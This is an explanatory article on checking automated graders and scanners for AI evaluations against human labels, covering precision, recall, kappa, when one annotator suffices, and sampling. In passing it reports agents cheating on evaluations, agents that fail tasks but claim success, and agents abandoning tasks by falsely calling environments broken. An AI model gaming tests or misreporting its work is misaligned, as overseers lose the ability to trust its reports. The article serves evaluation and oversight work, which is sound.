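# Checking automated graders against human labels: when one annotator is enough and when several are needed

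## What an automated grader is and why it is compared with human labels

An automated grader is a program or language model that assigns a label or score to the output of an AI system. Developers, government institutes and academic groups use graders in AI evaluations, the tests that measure what a system can do and how it behaves, because one evaluation can produce more text than its staff can read. The grader's labels determine the published result, such as the share of tasks the system solved or the share of its replies that were harmful. Graders make mistakes, so careful evaluators have people label a sample of the same outputs and compare the two sets of labels. Whether one person's labels are enough depends mostly on what the label is about.

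### Transcripts, graders and scanners

The material to be graded is usually a transcript, the record of one run of an AI system. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Its transcript contains the task instructions, the agent's messages and reasoning, and every tool call and its result. These transcripts can be long. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents based on nine models through 71 hacking exercises. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that this produced 6,390 runs, many with transcripts as long as a novel.

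The simplest grader for such material is string matching, a search for fixed words. UK AISI's *Scanners* gives the example of searching an agent's messages for "password", "secret" or "token". A code check runs the agent's program against a set of tests or compares a submitted answer with the stored one. For questions that neither method can settle, evaluators give a language model the transcript and ask it a yes-or-no question in plain English, such as whether a badly configured environment stopped the agent from finishing. This method is called "LLM-as-a-judge".

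String matching takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it ignores meaning. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that responded to a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and a note that the story was false. A grader that searches for refusal phrases finds none in this reply, so it counts the reply as harmful.

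A scanner is an automated grader that searches transcripts for a stated feature, such as a refusal, a call to a missing tool or a sign that the model has detected that it is being tested. A grader that scores task success returns a score for every run, but a scanner often returns a result only where it detects the feature. Someone who reads only the detections will therefore not see the cases the scanner missed.

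### What a wrong label can spoil

Defects in a benchmark's tasks or grading can distort its pass rates. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service clerk. They used language models to find runs that the benchmark might have failed wrongly, then checked each question by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had defects: stored answers that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or the grading. The share of tasks that an agent solved on all five of five attempts averaged 20.8% across the agents on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. These averages are equivalent to 10.4 of the 50 tasks and 10 of the 25, so the defective tasks contributed almost nothing to the full-set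 score. Some agents may well have made mistakes on the ambiguous tasks, but the published score counted every failure on the defective tasks as a lack of ability.

Harm rates can vary just as much between graders. Wan and colleagues applied eight graders to the same outputs, including 520 replies from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to harmful requests under one type of attack. A human annotator judged 5.0% of these replies harmful, while the classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark flagged 1.9% and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 7.7%. OpenAI's classifier flagged 34 replies that the annotator did not, and the string-matching test classed 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The two classifiers also ranked Llama-3 and its predecessor in opposite orders, though the difference found by HarmBench's classifier was not significant after correction for multiple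 comparisons. A larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), compared language-model judges with 6,442 human-verified labels in adversarial tests and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance.

Sometimes a grader's label is used only to flag logs for a person to read, not to calculate a statistic. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a language-model tool to search its old evaluation logs for agents that had cheated, and its staff then confirmed by hand each case of successful cheating they reported. Reading every log would have taken too long, and CAISI notes that spot checks can miss such rare behaviour. In this kind of search, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm only wastes a reader's time, while nobody investigates a missed case. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators looking for rare incidents, such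 as an agent deleting a database, to concentrate on reducing misses, since a person can easily sort the few alarms afterwards.

*Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators validate both judges and scanners against human labels on a representative sample. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government testing bodies from ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union.

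### Counting a grader's errors

A hypothetical team has 2,000 transcripts from a coding agent and two scanners to label them. The team wants a pass rate from the first scanner, which labels whether the submitted program runs, and a harm rate from the second, which labels whether the agent's reply is harmful. All the team's numbers are invented.

To check the first scanner, the team picks 100 transcripts at random and has a person label each one without seeing the scanner's answer. The human label is the reference label, and the sample that carries such labels is the validation set. It can be a very plain object. In Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI built with the software group Meridian Labs, a two-column file will do, with a transcript's identifier in one column and the value the scanner should have returned in the other, as Meridian Labs' *Validation* shows. Crossing the scanner's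 labels with the reference labels gives four counts (invented, like everything about this team):

| | Reference: runs | Reference: does not run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner: runs | 54 true positives | 8 false positives | 62 |
| Scanner: does not run | 6 false negatives | 32 true negatives | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Four measures come straight out of this table.

- Precision is the share of the grader's positive labels that the reference labels confirm: 54 / (54 + 8), or 87%.
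- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the reference positives that the grader finds: 54 / (54 + 6), or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of the reference negatives that the grader labels negative: 32 / (32 + 8), or 80%.
- Accuracy is the share of all items on which the two labels match: (54 + 32) / 100, or 86%.

The same definitions appear across evaluation software. *Detector Quality Metrics*, from the documentation of garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses, gives the same formula for precision. Which measure matters depends on the use. The invented scanner is wrong on 14 programs in 100, but its pass rate of 62% is close to the true 60% because its eight false positives and six false negatives nearly cancel. These errors matter little to someone who wants only the pass rate, but they would affect a study of the failed programs, because six of the 38 marked as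 failed actually ran.

In practice, a grader's errors may be mostly of one kind. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compares a language-model judge with human annotators on 500 replies. The two agreed that 183 were unsafe and 271 were safe. The judge flagged another 43 that the annotators considered safe, and missed three that they considered unsafe. Its recall was therefore 98% and its precision 81%, and it rated 45% of the sample unsafe, compared with the annotators' 37%. In all 43 false alarms, the reply clearly refused the request and then discussed the dangerous subject harmlessly. The paper reports the misses as 3 in 500, which understates the miss rate, because the judge could miss only the 186 replies that the annotators labeled unsafe.

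Accuracy has a worse problem when positives are rare. Suppose that 40 of the invented team's 2,000 transcripts, or 2%, contain a harmful reply. A scanner that never flags a transcript is right about the other 1,960, so its accuracy is 98%. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it made no positive labels.

The data from Wan and colleagues come close to this situation. Across two models, their annotator counted 48 harmful replies in 1,040, so that a grader which never fired would be 95.4% accurate. Their counts of misses and false alarms allow the same calculation for four of the graders they tested:

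| Grader | Misses (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% | 85% | 96.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 3 | 20 | 69% | 94% | 97.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 56% | 97.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% | 27% | 92.3% |
| A grader that never fires | 48 | 0 | none | 0% | 95.4% |

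OpenAI's classifier is less accurate than simply labelling every reply harmless. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier differ in accuracy by no more than half a percentage point, although Llama Guard 3 found 45 of the harmful replies and the HarmBench classifier found only 27. This is why evaluators who look for rare behaviour report precision and recall, often with a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from label frequencies alone.

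Rarity also lowers precision, even for a good scanner, so a precision figure applies only to the mix of outputs on which it was measured. Suppose the invented team's harm scanner has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 2,000 transcripts with 40 harmful ones, it catches 36 and also flags 98 harmless ones, so its precision is 27%. If half of the transcripts were harmful, the same scanner would catch 900 and wrongly flag 50, for a precision of 95%.

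### Who supplies the reference label

All of these measures treat the reference label as correct. If the annotator mislabels an item, a grader that labels it correctly is marked wrong. If a second careful annotator would have labelled the item differently, the grader's score depends on which of the two labelled it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this about their own numbers. The paper's first author assigned all 1,040 labels, and the paper presents them as one explicit reference, not as ground truth.

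UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* divides the work into seven stages: define the purpose, organise the transcripts, read some of them, refine the question, design the scanner, validate it, and use the results. For the validation stage, the guidance is that a single annotator can easily check the answer to an objective question, such as "Did the agent generate valid code". Subjective questions, such as "Was this output harmful", may need several annotators to account for disagreements or biases.

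The blog post is based on a longer paper, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, April 2026). Twelve of its twenty authors work at the Institute. The others come from CAISI, METR (a research organisation that evaluates AI agents), Princeton University, the RAND Corporation, Meridian Labs and the University of Cambridge. CAISI contributed lessons from its own transcript reviews, including its search for cheating, as it explains in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

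The paper gives its advice in a table that matches each type of criterion to a way of labelling and scoring. For an objective feature, such as whether a tool call succeeded, a program can sometimes measure the truth directly; otherwise one careful person labels the sample. The evaluator then computes precision, recall, accuracy and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the scanner also returns a confidence, the evaluator checks whether it matches how often the labels are correct, and can adjust the scanner's threshold for a positive label. To address false positives and negatives, the evaluator adds examples to the scanner's instructions. For a subjective feature, such as harmfulness, quality or tone, several people label the sample. The evaluator combines their labels, for instance by majority vote, or fits one statistical model to all the raters, and also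 measures how much the raters agree. The evaluator studies the disagreements before trying to fix the scanner, since they may come from an ambiguous category in its instructions.

The blog post says a subjective question "may" need several annotators, while the paper requires them. The paper also allows extra annotators on objective features, to catch errors of attention. If two annotators disagree about whether a program runs, one of them has made a mistake, and checking again will show who. But disagreement about whether a reply is harmful can persist however many times they check, and it then reveals something about the criterion that a single annotator's labels would have hidden.

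None of this is based on an experiment that compared one annotator with several. Dubois and colleagues describe their pipeline as a summary of current practice, acknowledge that much of what the field knows comes from informal trials, and list the right size for a validation set as an open question. They did follow their own rule with a scanner that detects refusals. They considered refusal fairly objective, so the researcher labelled the validation set alone.

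The invented team has one scanner for an objective criterion and one for a subjective criterion, and it follows the same steps for both. It decides whether the criterion is objective or subjective, draws the transcripts to label, and collects the human labels. It then scores the scanner against one annotator or a panel, and uses the measured errors to correct the pass rate or harm rate before reporting it.

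## Deciding whether a criterion is objective or subjective

A criterion is the question annotators answer when they label an item, together with the rules for answering it. It is objective if careful, informed annotators give the same answer, and subjective if they can give different answers without any of them being wrong. Code and harm each include criteria of both kinds, so the topic alone is not enough to classify a criterion. Changing a few words in the question can also make an objective criterion subjective, or the reverse.

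### One topic, several criteria

Suppose that one of the invented team's tasks asks the agent for a program that removes duplicate customers from a list. The loosest check is whether the program parses, meaning that its text follows the grammar of the programming language. A parser settles this at once, provided the criterion names the language version, since Python 3 rejects some programs that Python 2 accepts. Whether the program passes a given set of tests is just as objective once the team has fixed the tests and the machine that runs them. (Whether the tests are any good is a separate problem, and a common one in coding benchmarks.)

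Whether annotators agree that a program solves the stated problem depends on how precisely the problem is stated. If the task description defines duplicates as entries with the same email address, careful annotators will agree about nearly every program. If it doesn't define duplicates, one annotator may accept a program that merges "J. Smith" with "John Smith" at the same address, while another rejects it because the two could be father and son. Whether a maintainer would accept the program is even more subjective. Maintainers care about style, the size of a change and the outside libraries it brings in, and two maintainers of the same project can disagree about code that both understand. The team could instead ask whether the project's maintainer did accept the program, which anyone can look up. That criterion is objective, but it only records the decision one person made at the time.

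The team's own criterion, "the submitted program runs", is close to objective, but it leaves unclear whether a program counts as running if it waits forever for a keypress or takes two hours. Annotators would have much less to disagree about if the criterion were "finishes without an error within 60 seconds on the sample list".

Criteria about harm also range from objective to subjective. An annotator checking whether a reply names a chemical on an attached list needs only the list and a rule about trade names and formulas. Checking whether the reply gives usable instructions takes expertise and a standard of usability, because a recipe that leaves out a temperature may be enough for a chemist but not for a beginner. Whether the reply is harmful also depends on how likely misuse is, how much it matters that the information is freely available, and other such considerations. Two experts who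 agree on every fact about the reply can weigh these differently.

Even a criterion that looks mechanical can have two readings. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build automated checks for a language model that extracted well-known people and organisations from tweets. All nine wanted a rule against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to omit anything written as a hashtag, so that "#Nike" would yield nothing. Another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The software gave both the same check, a search for the hash character, which matched only the second participant's labels. Hamel Husain and Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, advise in hamel.dev's *AI Evals* that a team needs no human labels where code can check the condition directly, but the hashtag example shows that people first have to agree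 on what the condition is.

Dubois and colleagues found a gap in their refusal criterion too. Their scanner already matched the lone researcher's labels almost perfectly when they noticed that some agents abandoned tasks, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or the environment was broken. They rewrote the definition to count this as an indirect refusal. Another team might have counted it as a failure of ability, and the near-perfect match with one researcher's labels could not have revealed this ambiguity.

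An objective criterion can be hard for people to apply. Five of the nine practitioners in Shankar's study distrusted their own labels on some criteria because a program could assess those criteria better. For example, annotators judging by eye will disagree about whether a text exceeds 200 words, but only because some of them are wrong.

### Applying one view or collecting many

Whoever writes a criterion can try to decide each case in advance or leave it to the annotators' judgment. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) calls the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive.

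In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one view and the annotators apply it. If two annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and either can be fixed. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs these labels. In descriptive annotation, the annotators give their own views, and their disagreement is data about how views differ. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, and would lose much of their value by reducing them to one answer per item. Röttger and colleagues favor neither approach, but they criticize datasets whose creators never chose between them. Such datasets neither record the range of opinion nor apply one standard consistently.

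To see how much the instructions matter, they randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement between annotators and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several annotators and corrects for agreement expected by chance.

| Question and guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
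| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The groups labeled the same posts, so the extra 20 points of agreement came from the guidelines, not the topic. The middle row suggests that adding "according to our policy" and a one-line definition may not make a harm criterion objective. That group agreed no better than the group asked for their personal feelings, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views.

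Both approaches take a lot of work to do properly. Writing detailed guidelines requires knowledge of the subject, and annotators need training to apply them. Guidelines also never cover everything, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. A descriptive dataset that claims to represent a population needs dozens or hundreds of annotators for each item. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 annotators, but they labelled only 15 examples.

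### What a strict rubric can hide

The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply the detailed guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines describe what people mean by hateful. Suppose the invented team replaces "the reply is harmful" with "the reply names a chemical on the list". Two annotators now agree almost every time. But they flag a reply that warns a parent which cleaning products not to mix, and pass a reply that gives full instructions for a poison but calls it by a street name. If the team publishes the result as a harm rate, the high agreement will make a poor measure of harm look trustworthy.

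The strict rule also removes the evidence that annotators would have disagreed. Röttger and colleagues review a study that found non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If a team from one group writes its own assumptions into the guidelines, annotators from every group can apply them with excellent agreement, and the labels will have the same bias. Another study found that people in eight countries differed widely on how harmful sexually explicit language is, but those in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful. A single strict rule hides little disagreement about content like support for mass murder, but for sexually explicit language it produces matching labels that don't show which items people would have disputed.

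A team that still has good reasons to use a strict rule can name the result after the rule, as in "2% of replies name a listed chemical", and publish the rubric so that readers can object to it. Röttger and colleagues count this openness as an advantage of prescriptive annotation. The team can also ask several people "Is this harmful?" about a small part of the sample and check how often the rule's labels differ from their answers.

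### Testing the criterion on a pilot

Before deciding between one annotator and several, a team can have two people independently label the same small set. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide for web developers building AI features, recommends 30 to 50 examples, with a written reason for every label. The invented team uses 100. Neither annotator sees the other's labels or the scanner's. Afterwards, the two discuss the items they disagreed on and sort them by cause. They keep their original labels because the more junior annotator may give way in discussion without changing their mind.

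Some disagreements disappear when both annotators look again. For example, one may realize they missed the error message at the end of the transcript. The team corrects these mistakes and, if there are many, improves the display or adds a second reader.

In other cases, both annotators followed the rule as they understood it, like the two practitioners with their hashtags. In the Chrome guide's example, one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another takes it to mean bright colours. hamel.dev suggests asking what rule would make the next such decision clear. The team adds that rule and relabels every item it affects, including those on which the annotators had agreed. The team then tries the new wording on fresh transcripts, because a rule written to settle five known disputes may not work on others.

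One annotator's interpretation of a criterion can also change during grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two of their participants began by failing any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A pilot lets annotators change their minds about a criterion before their labels are used to check the grader.

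Missing information is a third cause of disagreement. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* lists overlooked information, alongside different readings of the rubric, as a reason two annotators disagree. Sometimes annotators were never given the information. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) checked whether the YouTube videos cited by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro support its claims. Their language-model judges worked from transcripts, titles and descriptions. When they also gave one judge the videos for a sample of 997 claims, split evenly between supported and unsupported, about 125 claims moved from unsupported to supported. Annotators who disagree for this reason need the same material, or a "cannot tell" option if the material does not exist.

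On the remaining items, both annotators have looked twice, read the rule the same way and know the same facts, but still disagree. These disagreements are differences of judgement, and they make the criterion subjective. The team either keeps both labels and plans for a panel, or deliberately adopts a narrower criterion and gives it a narrower name.

A forced choice between yes and no can exaggerate such differences. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that an annotator may consider both answers reasonable and pick one because the form requires it. Two annotators with the same view of a reply can then give opposite answers. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting annotators select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option.

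The Chrome guide treats disagreement between experts as a sign that the rubric is too vague, and tells teams to rewrite it until the experts agree. That is the right response to the disagreement between the two designers. But when experts differ in judgement, rewriting the rubric produces agreement by narrowing the question or pressuring someone to give in.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

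The simplest summary of a pilot is the share of items on which the annotators agree. It has the same weakness as accuracy when positives are rare: two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own overall share of yes and no answers but assigned them to items at random. If annotator A answers yes on a fraction a of the items and annotator B on a fraction b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

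Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For two annotators and yes/no labels, Dₒ is the share of items on which they differ. Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels differ. If n₁ of the n labels in the pool are yes and n₀ are no, then Dₑ = 2n₁n₀ / (n(n − 1)). Alpha also works with more than two annotators, with skipped items, and with rating scales, where it can count close ratings as a smaller disagreement than distant ones.

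The hypothetical team runs three pilots of 100 transcripts. It draws transcripts at random for the first and third pilots. For the second, it uses tasks that are likely to produce harmful replies.

| Pilot | Both yes | Both no | Only A yes | Only B yes | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs | 60 | 37 | 2 | 1 | 97% | 52.6% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
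| Reply is harmful, risky tasks | 15 | 65 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Reply is harmful, random transcripts | 1 | 95 | 2 | 2 | 96% | 94.2% | 0.31 | 0.32 |

In the first pilot, A answers yes 62 times and B 61 times. Chance agreement is 0.62 × 0.61 + 0.38 × 0.39 = 0.526, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526) = 0.94. The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.47 for the second pilot.

The third pilot had 96% agreement but the lowest kappa of the three. Each annotator found only three harmful replies, so chance alone would produce 94.2% agreement. The annotators exceeded that by 1.8 points out of a possible 5.8. Of the five replies that at least one annotator called harmful, they agreed on only one. The 96% mostly reflects harmless transcripts that nobody would have flagged, so kappa is more informative for a scanner meant to find harmful replies.

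This kappa can also change a lot when a single label changes. It would have been 0.56 if B had flagged one more of the replies that A flagged, and −0.02 if B had passed the one reply that both flagged. To find out whether people agree about harm, a team needs a pilot with more replies that might be harmful, like the second pilot.

The Chrome guide calls a kappa below 0.61 poor and requires a team to reach 0.61 before proceeding. It also warns that a kappa above 0.81 may mean the task is too easy. These cut-offs are conventions that don't follow from the formula for kappa, and kappa depends on how common positives are as well as on how accurately the annotators label. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 3% of items, independently of each other, on a criterion with a definite right answer. Their kappa will be about 0.88 if half of the items are positive, but about 0.37 if only 2% are. The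 annotators are equally accurate in both cases, but a team applying the 0.61 threshold would have to rewrite a sound rubric in the second.

A threshold can also let a subjective criterion pass as objective. In the team's second pilot, the 20 disagreements were three slips, five cases of an unclear rule, two of missing information and ten differences of judgement. If the team fixes the first three kinds, and half of those ten cases become a shared yes and half a shared no, agreement rises to 90% and kappa to 0.73, well above the Chrome guide's minimum. But the annotators still disagree about ten of the 30 replies that at least one of them considers harmful. In the first pilot, the three disagreements were two slips and a program that waited for a keypress. Once the rule covers keypresses, no disagreements remain, and one annotator can label the rest of the items.

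### A pilot that led to single labelling

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello used a pilot to make this decision in their audit of video citations. Deciding whether a video supports a claim can require judgment, because one of their categories of unsupported claim is overstatement, where the claim exaggerates the certainty or scope of its source, for instance by turning "might" into "is". In one example, the speaker in a video about a nail disorder says the changes become less frequent from the thumb to the other fingers, but Gemini's claim is that they become less severe. One language-model judge labeled the claim overstated, another labeled it unverifiable, and the third accepted it.

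Two annotators labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 43 of them (87.8%). The researchers considered this sufficient for each annotator to continue alone. They did not report kappa for these claims, and it could be high or low at that level of agreement. Kappa would be about 0.76 if each annotator had called half of the claims supported, but about 0.3 if each had called 90% of them unsupported. The lower value is plausible because the paper elsewhere describes the 49 claims as "flagged", so most of them may well have been unsupported.

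The researchers then compared three judges with each annotator separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with the first annotator on 82.4% of 102 claims and with the second on 94.1% of 101. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 20 percentage points. But the annotators labeled different claims, and only the first annotator's set included the 49 from the pilot. The first annotator may have been more lenient than the second, or may have had harder claims. All three judges agreed less often with the first annotator, by 5 to 12 points, which fits both explanations.

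Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello favour the explanation that GPT-5.2 was stricter than the first annotator. The model rejected 12 claims that this annotator accepted, and the researchers read these as borderline cases of overstatement. This is plausible, because GPT-5.2 flagged two to three times as many claims as the other judges across the full audit and put 60% to 66% of them in the overstated category. But only labels from both annotators on the same claims could show whether the difference came from the annotators or from the claims they were given. The figures do show that a team with only the first set of labels would have reported that its judge matched a human 82% of the time, while a team with only the second would have reported 94%. The researchers have released both annotators' labels for the 49 shared claims, with notes and confidence ratings, so anyone can check whether the six disagreements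 were slips or differences of judgement.

### Letting one expert decide

Many people who build AI products would rely on one annotator even for a clearly subjective criterion. Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. Colleagues can contribute, but the expert has the final say on quality. If a company feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad. They make an exception for organisations that span several fields or cultures, though they think one expert is often enough even there.

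In hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain gives three reasons for having one expert set the standard. People in a company disagree about what is acceptable, and no product will satisfy them all, so developers need one consistent target. The expert often cannot state the standard in advance and discovers it by passing and failing real outputs. An expert who has shaped the standard is also more likely to approve the final product. Husain draws on his work with more than 30 companies, and the later FAQ describes its contents as opinions about what works in most cases. Neither page compares products built under one expert with those built under a panel.

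The argument is a good one for a company's own decisions. The label records whether an output meets the company's standard, and if the company has given one person the authority to set that standard, a second opinion cannot prove that person wrong. In effect, the expert turns a subjective question into a prescriptive one. It would be different if the company published the share of its chatbot's replies that were harmful. Readers would interpret "harmful" in their own way, and one expert's labels cannot show whether they would have judged the same replies harmful. Husain nearly concedes this when he tells companies that rely on their leaders as experts to check the leaders' assumptions regularly against user feedback.

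Chrome for Developers warns that a judge built on one expert's labels will inherit that person's biases, and suggests two checks that need little extra labeling. In the first, the expert relabels a random 10% of the items a week later without seeing the earlier labels. This catches criteria drift, but not an unusual view that the expert holds consistently. In the second, another expert labels a small part of the same material, which tests whether anyone else shares the first expert's view. In the invented team's second pilot, annotators A and B each marked 25% of the replies as harmful before any corrections. But a developer who fixed the 25 replies A marked would have changed ten that B considered harmless and left ten that B considered harmful.

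## Choosing which outputs to label, and how many

The hypothetical team's pilots showed that one annotator is enough to label whether a program runs, but that several are needed to label harm. The team still has to choose which of the 2,000 transcripts people will read. Even if every human label is right, a badly drawn or badly weighted sample can make estimates of the grader's precision or recall far from the true values.

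### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection, so the share of each answer in the sample estimates its share in the whole collection. The team used such a sample to check its first scanner, which worked well because both answers were common. Random sampling is wasteful when one answer is rare. If 2% of transcripts contain a harmful reply, a random sample of 100 includes two of them on average, and about one such sample in eight includes none.

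Stratified sampling splits the transcripts into groups and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. The team can stratify by anything it knows about every transcript before labelling starts. The grader's label is an obvious choice, because positives are more common among the transcripts that a useful grader flags. Dubois and colleagues also recommend stratifying by task outcome and by the grader's confidence, so that the sample includes borderline cases. Stratifying by model helps when models express the same behaviour differently. For example, Dubois and colleagues' first refusal scanner, a keyword search, missed some refusals because the wording varied between model generations.

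Each extra variable multiplies the number of strata. Four models, two task outcomes and two scanner labels make 16 strata, so 300 labels leave about 19 for each. If the scanner makes no mistakes on the 19 transcripts in one stratum, its error rate there could still be about 15%.

Transcripts the scanner did not flag need labels too. Labels on flagged transcripts are enough to measure precision, but recall also depends on the scanner's misses, which are all among the unflagged transcripts.

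Leaving out any other group creates a similar gap. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that fail a task but claim success. A pattern-matching program separated these runs from those in which the agent admitted failure. To validate the program, the researchers drew 100 runs with each label and excluded those it had marked ambiguous. An annotator confirmed 92 of the claimed successes and 91 of the admitted failures, so agreement would be between 91% and 92% whatever the real mix of the two labels. But the annotator considered 11 of the 17 disputed runs ambiguous, and nobody checked the runs that the program had marked ambiguous.

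### Weighting the sample back to all 2,000 transcripts

Suppose the team's harm scanner flags 240 transcripts and leaves 1,760 unflagged. (Harmful replies are more common here than the 2% assumed earlier, and the numbers are again invented.) The team draws 120 flagged and 180 unflagged transcripts at random and gets a reference label for each.

| Scanner label | All transcripts | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in all |
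|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 120 | 90 (75%) | 240 × 90/120 = 180 |
| Not flagged | 1,760 | 180 | 9 (5%) | 1,760 × 9/180 = 88 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | 99 | 268 |

The team labelled half of the flagged transcripts but only about a tenth of the unflagged ones, so harmful replies that the scanner missed are underrepresented among the 300 labels. The last column corrects for this by scaling each stratum up to its full size. The scanner flagged an estimated 180 of 268 harmful replies, a recall of 67%. Treating the labels as one random sample would put recall at 91%, because the scanner flagged 90 of the 99 harmful replies the team found.

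The team can also do this by giving each labelled transcript a weight equal to the number of transcripts it represents. That is 240/120 = 2 for a flagged transcript and 1,760/180, or about 9.8, for an unflagged one, so the nine misses count as 88. The weights come from how the team drew the sample, so they stay the same if the team tests a different scanner on these labels. The new scanner's recall is the total weight of the harmful transcripts it flags, divided by the total weight of the harmful transcripts in the sample.

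Precision is 75% with or without weighting, because it uses only the flagged transcripts and the team drew those at random. Weighting raises specificity from 85% (171/201) in the raw sample to 97% (1,672/1,732).

The share of unflagged items that are positive is easy to confuse with the share of positives that the grader misses. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses a language model to find posts in which an AI agent discloses something about its owner. Annotators found six disclosures among 361 posts that the model had not flagged, and the paper calls this 1.7% share the false negative rate. That term usually means the share of all disclosures that the model misses, which is one minus recall. Suppose a classifier has 90% precision and 1.7% of its unflagged posts are disclosures. If it flags 30% of all posts, its recall is about 96%, but if it flags 1%, its recall is only about 35%.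 The paper correctly uses 1.7% as the probability that an unflagged post is a disclosure when it tests whether missed posts would change its main result.

### How uncertain the recall is

The team's recall of 67% depends heavily on nine harmful replies, and another draw of 180 unflagged transcripts could easily have contained six or thirteen. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a share p observed in n items, the Wilson interval is

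(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If 9 of 180 sampled replies are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the harmful rate runs from 2.7% to 9.2%. Across the 1,760 replies the grader did not flag, that is between 47 and 162 missed harmful replies. The grader caught 180 harmful replies, so its recall could be anywhere from 53% (180/(180 + 162)) to 79% (180/(180 + 47)).

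This calculation treats 180 as the exact number of harmful flagged replies. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes the same substitution for cases where the number of true positives is known exactly. Where the number is an estimate, the paper suggests a bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times and recalculates recall each time. The simpler method is adequate here because the flagged stratum adds little uncertainty. The interval for its share of harmful replies is 67% to 82%, and that range by itself would move recall only between about 64% and 69%.

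Recall estimates of this kind can also be biased. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied them in searches of large document collections, such as those lawyers run before a trial. In one example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the other 100,000, so true recall is 25%. With a sample of 100 documents from each group, the estimates average 31%. About one time in 20, the sample of unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, and the estimate is 100%.

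The usual symmetrical interval, based on the normal distribution, fits such lopsided estimates poorly. Webber instead uses the sample to simulate, many times over, how many relevant documents each group might plausibly contain, calculates recall from each pair of numbers, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In all three of Webber's scenarios, this was the most accurate method tested.

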